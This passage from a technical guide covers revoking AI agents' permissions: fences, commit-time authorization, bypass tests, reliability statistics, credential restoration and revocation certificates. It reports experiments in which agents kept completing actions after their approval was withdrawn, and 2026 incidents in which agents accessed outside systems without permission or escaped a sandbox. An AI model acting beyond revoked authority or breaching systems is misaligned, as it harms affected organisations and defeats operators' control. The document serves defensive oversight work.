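where $R$ is the whole set of withdrawn grants. In randomly generated graphs, combining separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets of two to four grants that the researchers tried. This matters most in emergencies, when operators are likely to withdraw many grants together.

The IETF's *Authorization revocation* (2026), another working draft, would let an authorization server revoke permissions in batches by agent ID and pass the revocation on to delegates. That suits an agent that someone has taken over completely. Revoking by agent ID would be too broad for the sub-agent, because the operator wants to withdraw only one of its two grants.

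These questions are older than AI agents. In 2001, Hagström and colleagues published *Revocations—A Classification*, which distinguished different meanings of revoking a permission, including whether the revocation cascades to delegates. Zhu and Wang place the paper among research on which permissions should survive a change of policy. An operator has to decide which should survive before anyone can say whether a revocation was correct. But neither the classification nor *VERA* deals with a refund that is already in a queue, and *VERA* explicitly leaves the delivery of revocations to another system.

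### What Zhu and Wang tested

Zhu and Wang wrote their own suite of 17 test cases. It runs without any live provider, with a file as the ledger, a separate worker process in place of an agent and harmless records in place of payments. In seven of the cases, a worker acknowledges a cancellation and then tries to complete work that it had already scheduled:

| What the controller did | Cases | The late effect |
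|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Also retired the epoch, without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Also retired the epoch and installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a second process that had opened the ledger before the cut | 1 | Refused |

In every comparison of the first three methods, the work was scheduled before the controller intervened, so the difference is due to the fence. The other ten cases included missing evidence, a message in transit, a move to a second permission and a job that needed two permissions but presented one. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang expected.

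A second program, which shared no code with the ledger and had its own list of expected results, then checked the records, and its results matched on all 17. Zhu and Wang also altered the records in 44 ways, for example by making a message appear to be sent after the epoch was retired. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions, even though Zhu and Wang had recalculated the digital fingerprints each time so that a mismatch wouldn't reveal the change.

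These results show that the program follows its design in the situations its designers thought of, but not that the design works with an actual queue or payment company. Labels such as "MCP" and "A2A" in the suite describe types of service, and Zhu and Wang make no claim about real ones. The general case for the protocol depends on their proof and its assumptions. A useful next test would run the protocol with a commercial queue and a payment provider's test system to find out whether those services can supply the receipts it needs.

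### Authorization at the moment of the effect

A fence must check whether each incoming request still has valid authority. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a rule for this check called commit-time authorization. At the moment an effect becomes permanent, the service must find one complete justification for it, including a live approval for exactly that effect, up-to-date facts on which the approval depended, completed prerequisites and a path that nobody has cancelled.

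A single approval must meet all the conditions that a service checks. Suppose a manager approves a refund for version 7 of an invoice. The invoice changes, and the manager approves the refund for version 8 but then withdraws that second approval. A service that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval matching the current version would find the first for version 7 and the second for version 8. It would then pay the refund, although no live approval covers version 8.

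Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents stop by themselves when their authority changes. The agents worked on 18 tasks, with instructions that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool that it could use to check the current status. On a path without a protective check, these were the numbers of tasks that agents completed without authority:

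| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused to answer some requests. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol because that model used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while other models often didn't check. Of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions after a notice, 12 happened because Qwen had sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could arrive.

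An operator that revokes a permission should tell the agent, because a capable model will usually stop. But a notice can't replace the fence, since it may arrive too late and some models ignore it. The service that applied Santos-Grueiro's rule completed no unauthorized effects, but that follows from the design, because the scoring used the same rule.

An agent that is refused one action can also turn to another that it is still allowed to take. In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish software after someone had silently revoked permission to publish to the live site. All 12 attempts succeeded without a check of the approval, and none succeeded with it. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent published to a test site instead, as its instructions allowed. Operators should make sure that any fallback is one they would want.

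The rule is harder to apply when one company records approvals and another performs the effect. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation, which the approval service issues for one exact effect and the other service uses up as it acts. The reservation remains valid if someone withdraws the approval in the meantime. If it lasts $\tau$ seconds and each clock is within $\epsilon$ seconds of the correct time, the effect can happen up to

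$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, that is 31 seconds. To revoke faster, the approval service would need a way to cancel reservations or to take part in the final decision.

In Zhu and Wang's terms, such a reservation is another carrier. They consider Santos-Grueiro's rule a natural check for a fenced enforcement point, which decides whether a single effect may go ahead. Their own protocol addresses whether more effects from the old permission could arrive.

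### Assumptions, and services that nobody can certify

Zhu and Wang prove that a "quiescent" verdict is never false if their assumptions hold. The main ones are:

- Every grant goes through the ledger, and every carrier has an accurate record of the permissions it is using.
- The manifest includes every service and route by which the old permission could cause an effect.
- Each enforcement point records its fence and the effects it accepts in a single order, and refuses everything under the old permission after the fence.
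- Every message between services has a unique record and one final outcome.
- These records survive crashes, and nobody can forge the signatures on them.

The manifest is probably the easiest to get wrong, because nothing shows that a forgotten route is missing. If someone in accounts connected the agent to a second payment service without recording it, every listed service could give a perfect report while the unlisted one kept paying refunds.

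The proof doesn't guarantee that the verdict will ever be "quiescent". That requires every service to respond eventually and every message to reach a final outcome. If a provider stays offline, the verdict can remain negative indefinitely.

Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) is about checking the evidence rather than collecting it. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee's framework covers an agent's authority, running work, commitments and operational state. A verifier compares the evidence with a written specification of what counts as closed, but doesn't retire an epoch or install a fence. Zhu and Wang's protocol could carry out the shutdown, and Lee's verifier could then check the result.

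Neither approach can make up for a service that provides no evidence. Suppose the payment provider can't list its pending refunds, can't refuse those that rely on the old permission, and doesn't set a deadline for them. In Zhu and Wang's comparison, the company then sees the same thing whether the provider has no pending refunds or has one that it will pay tonight.

No method that uses only the visible evidence can give the right verdict in both situations. "Quiescent" would be correct in the first, where nothing remains to be done, but wrong in the second, so the safe verdict is "indeterminate". Better logs at the company wouldn't change this, because the missing information is in the provider's systems. Waiting helps only if the provider enforces an expiry date.

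An MCP server that only acknowledges cancellation is opaque in this sense. So is an A2A agent at another company if it reveals nothing about the work it has passed on. The operator can still limit what such an agent can do. If the agent can issue refunds only through the company's own refund tool, a fence there stops later refunds, even if the agent still has some queued. Before giving an outside agent a more direct route, such as an account with the payment provider, the operator should find out whether that provider can list pending refunds and block them.

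## What can be guaranteed by construction and what is inferred from records

A fence at the refund tool lets the operator guarantee that no later refund from an outside agent will get through, but only if the agent has no other way to pay one. If the agent has another way, the operator needs logs and tests to argue that nobody has used it.

### The bypass test

Das's Internet-Draft *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (August 2026) proposes a last check just before a tool runs and gives a test for whether a guarantee by construction holds. Das calls the component that makes this check a "finality sink", and a component qualifies "only if bypassing it makes the effect technically non-completable". To apply the test, the operator asks whether an action such as a refund could still happen if something bypassed the enforcement point.

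The accounts department's fence does badly on this test:

| Route to a refund | Does the fence at the refund tool stop it? |
|---|---|
| A call to the refund tool under the revoked permission | Yes |
| A request to the sub-agent, which has its own permission for the tool | Only if the tool checks which department the job came from |
| The payment provider's website, in a browser that someone left signed in | No |
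| A command that sends the provider a key found on the company's server | No |

Das requires every such route either to apply the same check or to be unable to produce the effect. An operator that closes the routes one at a time has to know them all. It is safer for the payment provider to accept refunds only with a key that never leaves the refund tool, because then even a route that nobody thought of will fail.

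What can be guaranteed also depends on how the operator describes the effect. It is fairly easy to guarantee that no refund is issued under the accounts agent's permission. A guarantee that no money leaves the company because of this agent would also have to cover credit notes, discounts and a payment that a clerk makes next week to a false bank account number the agent supplied.

Das admits that some risk remains if a call can bypass the check, or if an argument is itself a program that the tool will run. For example, a gateway may approve a call to a database tool without interpreting the query inside it. Das calls both unacceptable design failures, but that label doesn't help an operator find them.

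The draft also suggests four checks on production logs. Three concern calls that reach the gateway, such as whether each high-risk call used up its own authorisation. The other is the bypass test, and the gateway's log is not enough to run it because a call that goes around the gateway leaves no entry there.

Das is an independent inventor with pending patent applications on some of these ideas. The draft is an individual proposal without official standing, and it reports no trials. The definition is still useful because an operator can apply it to any enforcement point without adopting the rest of the design.

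### Safeguards and their assumptions

Each of these safeguards guarantees something, but only under an assumption that the operator has to check separately:

| Safeguard | Guarantee | Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission never issued | The agent has no such permission to use | No broader permission includes it | A role or group that covers the same action |
| Credential never shown to the agent | The agent cannot copy or leak it | It stays inside the gateway | An error message that prints the key |
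| Single use | At most one operation per grant | Every gateway checks the same lasting record | A restored backup in which a used grant looks unused |
| Expiry checked by the service | No new call succeeds after the set time | The service checks every call against a correct clock | A slow clock, or an automatic renewal |
| Forwarder cut | No later message passes through it | The agent has no direct reference to the tool | A reply that contained one |
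| Descendants deleted | No capability derived from the chosen one remains | The kernel recorded every derivation | A copy made from a different capability |
| Network route absent | The agent's machine cannot reach the service | The block covers every connection | A second machine that relays the traffic |

Never issuing a permission is the strongest of these guarantees during an incident, because nobody has to revoke anything or notify a server. The others depend on earlier setup that may have changed since.

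A mathematical proof still depends on assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description. For instance, the seL4 proofs don't cover devices that write directly to memory, and CHERI's guarantees assume that no fault flips a bit they depend on. Proofs can also contain mistakes. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

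An operator can still put a number on its doubt. If a guarantee rests on $k$ assumptions and $d_i$ is the probability that assumption $i$ is false, then

$$P(\text{the guarantee fails}) \le d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k.$$

If revocation depends on five assumptions and there is a 1% doubt about each, the probability that at least one is false is at most 5%, even if the assumptions tend to fail together. This 5% measures doubt about the assumptions, not how often revocation fails. If all five hold, revocation works every time, and if one is false, it may fail every time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) draw the same distinction, arguing that good development practice is evidence about the "probability of perfection" but doesn't support any particular small failure rate.

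### What an operator can only infer

Some things that an operator would like to promise don't follow from any design it controls:

- Nobody else has a copy of the Google API key. An unused copy leaves no trace.
- Google will refuse the key within 30 minutes. The delay depends on servers that the customer cannot inspect and that Google can change at any time.
- The logs are complete. Numbered entries reveal a deleted line, but not an event that never reached the log.
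- The agent did no harm before the cut. This depends entirely on what someone recorded at the time and whether anyone understood it.
- The agent will not look for another route. Tests show what a model did under the conditions of the tests.

The last claim is especially fragile. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 stopped after a notice that its authority had changed, but usually continued when it got no notice. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that software's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to use a measurement from one environment to predict reliability in another. For an agent, a new model version or an extra tool is enough to change the environment.

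The operator can sometimes replace a claim inferred from records with one that it can guarantee. For example, it cannot show that no copies of the key exist, but it can restrict the key to the gateway's network address so that a copy won't work from anywhere else. Similarly, if every route to a refund goes through the fence, the operator needs to know less about what the agent might try to do.

### What a clean run of tests is worth

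For everything else, the operator has to test. Suppose each trial revokes a permission and then tries to use it, and every attempt fails as it should. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), use a simple model in which each trial goes wrong with the same probability $p$. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent trials is then

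$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

To get an upper bound on $p$ from a clean run, find the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Any larger $p$ would make the observed result rarer still, so this is the 95% upper bound.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
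| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

The top two rows correspond to PORTICO's tests of old handles. For large $n$ the bound is close to $3/n$, so it takes about 30,000 clean trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. If a trial fails and someone repairs the fault, the operator should restart the count. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time.

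Whether 30,000 trials are practical depends on how long each one takes. Butler and Finelli show that if a system receives ten inputs per second and is as reliable as critical aircraft software must be, testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure. If the system received one input a month and each test still took a tenth of a second, the wait would be 16 days.

Revocation is closer to the slow system. Suppose the accounts department expects to revoke something once a month for ten years, or 120 times, and wants a 99% chance that every revocation works. The failure rate then has to be below

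$$1-0.99^{1/120} \approx 0.000084,$$

which takes about 36,000 clean trials to show. At a tenth of a second each, the company could test its own gateway in an hour. With a deleted Google key and a 30-minute wait per trial, the same number would take about two years, one after another.

By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, so they worried more about the test harness, which runs the trials, and the oracle, which decides whether each trial passed. An oracle for revocation could easily be wrong. ERNW saw Microsoft services refuse a request and then accept later ones, so an oracle that declares success at the first refusal would make the same mistake in all 36,000 trials.

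The trials also have to vary the conditions, for example by changing the timing, restarting the gateway halfway through or sending the call to a different copy of it. Butler and Finelli note that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that its failures look random only because its inputs vary. Presenting the same revoked handle 30,000 times to an idle gateway is therefore not much better than presenting it once. Even with varied trials, the bound applies only to the mix of cases tested, and a thief will repeat whichever case works rather than pick cases at random.

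### Starting from ignorance

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what the observer believed before the test. For an observer who knows nothing at all about a system that fails at a constant rate, they find that after a clean period $t_0$ the chance of a further clean period $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If a gateway has run for 30 days without wrongly accepting a call, such an observer should give it an even chance of running another 30 days without an error. The chance that it gets through the rest of its first year without one is $30/365$, or about 8%.

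Most operators know more than the test record. They may have read the gateway's code or know that it refuses everything by default. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but there is time to test it for only a thousand. An observer can conclude that the system meets this goal only by more or less believing it beforehand, and that belief needs a scientific basis. An operator that wants to make a strong claim about revocation therefore has to get most of its confidence from the design and use testing to check for gross mistakes.

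A vendor's good record adds only limited confidence in its next product. If ten previous products all met a requirement and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the eleventh will also meet it is $11/12$, or about 92%. This figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the resemblance.

Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect think measuring design faults with probabilities is infeasible, and that demanding such figures tempts people to deceive themselves. Others have used the 1993 argument to defend certifying software by its development process, on the grounds that nobody can demonstrate the numbers anyway. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two certification methods means asking which one lets fewer bad systems through, which is a question about probability.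 Their reply is convincing, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most critical software while accepting that very high reliability is hard to show this way.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available, and Littlewood and Strigini say they did not set a universal one. A gateway of a few hundred lines of code that returns yes or no is much easier to test than a cloud provider's permission system.

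### The longest of ten delays

Leon measured Google's deletion delay in ten trials, so each result is a time instead of a pass or a fail. If conditions stay the same, the next delay is as likely as any of the ten earlier ones to be the longest of the eleven, so the probability that it exceeds the longest measured delay is $1/11$, or about 9%.

For $k$ measured delays and $m$ future ones, the chance that at least one future delay sets a new record is

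$$\frac{m}{k+m}.$$

If the accounts department deletes ten keys during a bad year, it has an even chance of seeing a delay longer than any Leon measured. Reducing that risk to 1% for a single deletion would take 99 measurements.

The formula does not estimate how much longer the new record might be. Leon's advice to wait 30 minutes adds about seven minutes to his longest result. That margin is a judgement and may be a good one, but the ten trials took place over two days, and Google's servers may behave differently during an outage or after a software change.

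### Two barriers are not twice as good

An operator who adds a second safeguard to make up for weak evidence about the first can multiply the two failure rates only if the safeguards fail independently. If they do, and the gateway wrongly lets 1 call in 100 through while a network block also misses 1 in 100, about 1 call in 10,000 would get past both.

Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program so that one version could work where another failed. Reliability improved, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar errors, and an input that was hard for one version tended to be hard for the rest. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at very low failure rates.

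The gateway and the network block both depend on someone's list of the services that the agent can reach, so both miss a payment account that nobody recorded. A second barrier is still worth having, but the operator shouldn't multiply the two failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail unless it can explain why they wouldn't fail for the same reason.

### Incident records and their delays

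In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents had reached other organisations' systems without permission. The dates show how slowly records can turn into knowledge:

| Incident | The agents acted | The developer found out | Those affected were told | The public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
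| Anthropic's three cases | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |

The Medicare portal publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline of the breach, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, which it did by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. The agency concerned opened the email about a day and a half later. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

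*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had existed for at least 84 days before anyone looked for it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing. An operator therefore can't assume that its agent did no harm because nobody has complained.

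Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. If Anthropic had read a random sample of 10,000, the chance of missing all six would have been

$$\left(1-\frac{10{,}000}{141{,}006}\right)^6 \approx 64\%.$$

Even the full review's count included only the cases known at the time. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, says it contained an incident in its own tests within about an hour of discovering it. That hour doesn't include the time before discovery. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog, dates the agents' activity to 25–28 July. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but 17 of the actions came from one model. Scientific American reports that seven models were tested, so the overall rate isn't a good estimate for any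 one of them.

Sometimes the target's records reveal an attack sooner. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack by OpenAI's agents, three days after the last action in its reconstruction of the attack. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. In a later case, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports three events in October 2026 in which agents from another organisation's evaluation targeted Epoch AI's site. Epoch AI says the agents accessed no private data.

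The typical delay between the first action in an incident and its disclosure is probably longer than the published figures. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents that the security company Manifold compiled. The median delay was 70 days, and 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. The list leaves out incidents that companies are still investigating or have decided not to report, and these include the longest delays.

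California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public but told investigators about more than 80. It also alleges that during a training run in September, OpenAI detected an agent outside its sandbox within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. No court has tested these claims, but if the second is true, a prompt alert doesn't show that the run was stopped promptly.

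### What "no evidence" means

OpenAI told the Australian agency that its review had found "no evidence" that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. A briefing for the minister repeated the phrase on 18 September, while the agency's security staff were still checking their logs to see whether OpenAI's account was complete.

The value of a statement that no evidence of reuse was found depends on what the searchers could see. If the server doesn't log file reads, a review of its logs will find no evidence that the agent read a file, even if it did. The statement would be more useful if it specified which logs existed, what period they covered and whether the agent could have altered them.

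According to ITPro, the portal doesn't contain individual records, which is a better reason to believe that nobody's medical history leaked. This guarantee by construction would hold even if every log were missing, but it assumes that the portal's server gave no access to other systems that do contain such records.

### Why guarantees still need records

Anthropic's incidents are a good reason to keep logs, even though guarantees do much better than logs. Anthropic's instructions to the models said that they had no internet access. Both Anthropic and the partner that supplied the test systems believed this, and they relied on the missing network route as their safeguard. A misconfiguration had left the route open, so a certificate based on the design alone would have been false from April onwards. Nobody knew the route was open until Anthropic read the transcripts.

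A single contrary entry is enough to show that an assumption is false, whereas no number of clean entries can show that it is true. The most useful records are therefore those that would look different if the assumption were wrong:

| Assumption | Record that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| The refund tool is the only route to a refund | A refund at the payment provider with no matching entry at the tool |
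| The agent never sees the API key | The key's text in a conversation log |
| The agent's machine has no route to the internet | A reply from an outside address |
| All gateways share one record of used grants | Two payments under one operation number |

To find refunds that went around the tool, the accounts department has to start from the payment provider's list and look for each refund in the tool's log. Starting from the log would confirm that every approved refund was paid, but it would miss the refunds that bypassed the tool, because they appear only on the provider's list.

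## Keeping revoked permissions from returning, and writing the certificate

Comparing the payment provider's list with the refund tool's log shows whether anyone has bypassed the tool so far. The operator also has to stop the accounts agent's permissions from coming back, which can happen by accident. The operator can then write a certificate, a signed statement of what it revoked, when, on which paths, on what evidence and under which assumptions.

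### Restored credentials

Cloud providers let customers undo deletions in case they delete something by mistake. An administrator can restore a Google API key within 30 days of its deletion by supplying either its identifier or its text, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud services api-keys undelete*. After that, Google Cloud purges the key. Restoring a key also makes any leaked copies work again.

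Other credentials come back in different ways:

- A Google service account returns with all its roles if someone restores it within 30 days, according to Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts*.
- A workload identity pool lets programs outside Google exchange their own credentials for Google ones. Deleting the pool stops the credentials it has already issued from giving access, but Google Cloud warns that any unexpired ones work again if someone restores the pool.
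- A restored key for the search service Algolia has no expiry date, even if the original did (Algolia's *Restore API key*). Algolia keeps up to 1,000 deleted keys and then discards the oldest. Under that rule, a company that deletes 100 keys a year could restore one after nearly ten years.

To prevent this, the operator should separate the authority to delete from the authority to restore. Google Cloud requires a specific permission to restore an API key, so the operator can withhold that permission from the agent and from most administrators. The operator can also remove a service account's roles before deleting the account, so that a restored account can do nothing until someone grants it new roles.

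### Old configuration files

Many companies keep their permissions in files and use software to apply those files to live systems. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, has a command for this. According to Kubernetes' *kubectl auth reconcile*, the command adds any permission or user that is in the file but missing from the live system. It removes extra ones only if the administrator asks.

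If an operator removes the agent from the live system but leaves it in the file, the next run of the command puts the agent back. If the operator removes the agent only from the file, the agent keeps its access.

Argo CD, a program that keeps a Kubernetes system in line with files stored in Git, can automatically undo an emergency revocation made by hand on the live system. Its documentation describes a "self-heal" option that restores the state in the files whenever the live system differs from it. The option is off by default, but a later update could still reapply the old file.

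In an emergency, the operator should pause this software, revoke the permission on the live system, correct the file and then restart the software. Keeping the epoch at the gateway, outside the files, gives more lasting protection. An old file could then make the agent eligible for a grant again, but the gateway would refuse the agent's old grant because its epoch would be outdated.

### Old backups

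Suppose the operator raises the accounts epoch from 4 to 5 on Monday. On Tuesday the gateway's disk fails, and the company restores Sunday's backup. The restored database lists epoch 4 as current, so the agent's revoked token works again.

Zhu and Wang assume in their model that recovery never returns an epoch or a fence to an earlier state. Their restart test doesn't show how to ensure this, because the restarted ledger loaded its latest saved state, not an older copy.

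The operator can meet the assumption by recording the highest epoch in a separate place that the backup doesn't cover and that accepts only increases. After restoring a backup, the gateway sets its epoch to

$$e = \max(e_{\text{backup}},\, e_{\text{separate}}) + 1.$$

In the example this gives $\max(4, 5) + 1 = 6$. Epoch 5 would be enough to keep the agent out, but the gateway might then accept some single-use grants a second time. These grants were issued and used under epoch 5 before the disk failed, and the restored database has no record of them. Moving to epoch 6 cancels them all, though everyone then has to request new grants. If the gateway can't read the separate record, it should refuse every call.

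### Reused names

Babu and Kandaswamy's *Use user IDs in IAM policies for access control and automation* gives the example of an employee with the AWS username j.doe. The employee leaves, and the company deletes the account but later gives the same username to a new employee. The new employee receives the old one's permissions because the policies refer to the name. The same could happen if a replacement agent were also named "accounts-agent". They recommend using the unique ID that AWS assigns to each user. They note that templates for CloudFormation, AWS's configuration tool, return a user's name by default, which makes it easy to use names by accident.

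In some policies, AWS already stops a new role from getting a deleted role's access by reusing its name. When an administrator names a role in a trust policy, AWS stores the role's unique ID instead, so a later role with the same name doesn't match. But a policy can also identify a role through a condition on its name. AWS doesn't convert names in conditions to IDs, so a new role with the old name gets the old role's access.

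The consequences are reversed for denials. A denial linked to the old ID doesn't apply to the new role, while one that matches the name does. The operator should therefore grant access by ID and deny it by name.

A new Google service account with the same name as a deleted one is a separate identity and gets none of the old account's roles. The deleted account's entries can remain in policies for up to 60 days. According to the documentation for Terraform, another configuration tool, Google refuses to grant a permission to a name while the same policy contains an entry for a deleted account with that name. The operator can avoid the problem in its own gateway by giving each agent a random identifier and never reusing it.

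### Fresh requests

An agent may also regain a permission by requesting it again, which happens automatically on some systems. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* explains that several AWS services that run programs, including its rented servers (EC2), supply temporary credentials and keep renewing them. If the accounts agent ran on such a server, it would receive a new session soon after the operator revoked the old ones. The operator would also have to detach the role from the server.

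A human reviewer may mistake a request for invoice access for a routine one and approve it, as they did last month. The operator should keep a list of permissions revoked after incidents and allow only the person responsible for handling the incident to grant them again. Any automatic approval rule has to check the same list. A new grant should have a new identifier and the current epoch, so that approving it doesn't also revive the old grant.

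The operator can test each of these protections with credentials created for the purpose:

| Way back | Check | Result if the protection works |
|---|---|---|
| Restored credential | Delete a test key, then try to restore it as the agent and as an ordinary administrator | The provider refuses both attempts |
| Old configuration file | Do a dry run, which lists changes without making them, then run the software for real | Neither run adds the agent |
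| Old backup | On an isolated machine, restore a backup from before the revocation and present a revoked test grant | The gateway refuses the grant |
| Reused name | Delete a test role that has access, create another with the same name and call the service | The service refuses the call |
| Fresh request | Request the permission as the agent | The request goes to the person responsible for the incident |

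### From stop order to certificate

The following example uses figures invented for illustration, but the AWS and Google rules in it are real.

At 09:40 on Monday 5 October 2026, the operator learns about the malicious invoice. All refunds go through a gateway that holds the payment provider's only refund key. The gateway checks which department's grant authorizes each job, including jobs from the sub-agent. The agent runs on the company's own server, and its configuration contains the Google API key. The operator has a script ready for this kind of emergency.

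| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:39 | The agent's session under the accounts role opens another session under the archive role, which gives access to older invoices |
| 09:40 | The script raises the accounts epoch from 4 to 5 at the refund gateway, revokes the accounts role's sessions, removes the agent's right to assume the role, deletes the Google key and stops the agent and its supervisor program |
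| 09:50 | The operator finds the archive session in AWS's activity log, revokes that role's sessions and repeats the revocation for the accounts role |
| 09:55 | The operator corrects the configuration files and withdraws the permission to restore Google keys |
| 09:57 | Google accepts a test call with the deleted key for the last time |
| 11:00 | The last archive session that the agent could have opened expires |
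| 11:10 | The operator issues the certificate |

The script closes the refund gateway first because refunds can do the most harm. The gateway refuses the next call under epoch 4. The agent had queued 12 refunds. The gateway accepted 3 before the fence, and it refuses the other 9 when the sub-agent delivers them. Once the fence is in place, the gateway signs a receipt for each accepted refund.

The AWS sessions take longer to deal with. The accounts session had 40 minutes left at 09:40, so it would have expired at 10:20 even without a revocation. It had opened the archive session at 09:39. When a program uses one role's credentials to assume another role, AWS limits the new session to one hour, so the archive session can last until 10:39, 19 minutes after the accounts session would have expired. The denial that AWS attached to the accounts role doesn't affect the archive session.

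The denials on the two roles probably took effect within minutes, but AWS doesn't confirm when every server has applied them, so the operator also waits for the sessions to expire. It allows until 10:00 for the 09:40 denial to reach the servers that issue new sessions. An archive session that the agent opened just before 10:00 would end by 11:00, even if the activity log missed it.

It also depends on which roles can assume which others. The one-hour limit applies to each session, and AWS allows a role to assume itself if its trust policy permits it. If the archive role could do this, an archive session could keep opening new sessions before the old ones expired. The operator checks the trust policies and finds that the accounts role could assume only the archive role, and that the archive role could not assume any role.

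### The completed certificate

The operator begins by identifying the grant by its unique number, the retired epoch (4) and the time of the cut. It then lists what the certificate doesn't cover: refunds that staff make on the payment provider's website, invoices the agent had already read, and the sub-agent's permission from customer service. The rest of the certificate covers one path at a time:

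| | Refunds | Invoices on AWS | Google API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Refunds under the accounts grant, epoch 4, including the 12 queued jobs | Reading invoices through the agent's accounts session or any session opened from it | Calls to Google with any copy of the key |
| Time | Closed from 09:40 | Closed from 11:00 | Deleted at 09:40; closing time unknown |
| Evidence | Gateway log up to entry 5,140, with 3 receipts and 9 refusals; the payment provider's list of refunds | Denial policies, trust policies, activity log and AWS's one-hour limit | Google's record of the deletion; no test call accepted from 09:57 to 11:10 |
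| Assumption | The payment provider accepts refunds only with the gateway's key | AWS enforces expiry and issued no session in this chain after 10:00 | No documented maximum delay to rely on |
| Verdict | Closed, after 3 refunds | Closed | Indeterminate |
| Statement expires | At the next change to the gateway or the provider account, and by 5 January 2027 | At the next change to either role's policies, and by 5 January 2027 | 4 November 2026, when the 30 days for restoring the key end |
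| Signatory | The engineer who runs the gateway | The cloud administrator | The cloud administrator, for the observations only |

The log entry number in the evidence row prevents anyone from adding a record later to justify a claim that was unsupported when it was signed. Zhu and Wang link each service's report to the last log entry it relies on and to a digital fingerprint of the evidence up to that point. Their verifier also won't issue a second, different certificate for the same shutdown, so an operator can't keep requesting certificates until it gets a better one.

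The expiry dates apply to the claim that a path remains closed. It will stay true that the gateway refused nine attempts, but a new version of the gateway might accept a tenth. Zhu and Wang require a new shutdown and new evidence if the list of services or a policy changes. The three-month limit is the operator's own choice, in case someone makes a change without reporting it.

The statement about each path should be signed by the person who can see that path's records. A valid signature proves only who made a statement, so someone who took no part in the revocation should review the evidence and sign the overall verdict. Here the overall verdict is indeterminate because the verdict for one path is indeterminate. Zhu and Wang's verifier would not issue a certificate in this case, because it requires everything to be quiescent. The operator's version is still useful because the finance director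 can learn from it that refunds have stopped and that the status of the Google key remains uncertain.

### Why the Google path stays indeterminate

By 11:10, 90 minutes had passed since the operator deleted the key, nearly four times the longest delay Leon measured. The operator can reasonably plan as if the key no longer works. But Leon found no specific documentation of the delay for these keys and no way for a customer to confirm that the delay has ended. He also couldn't tell whether sending requests faster would have revealed longer delays. The operator's test calls would have given the same results even if a server they never reached still accepted the key.

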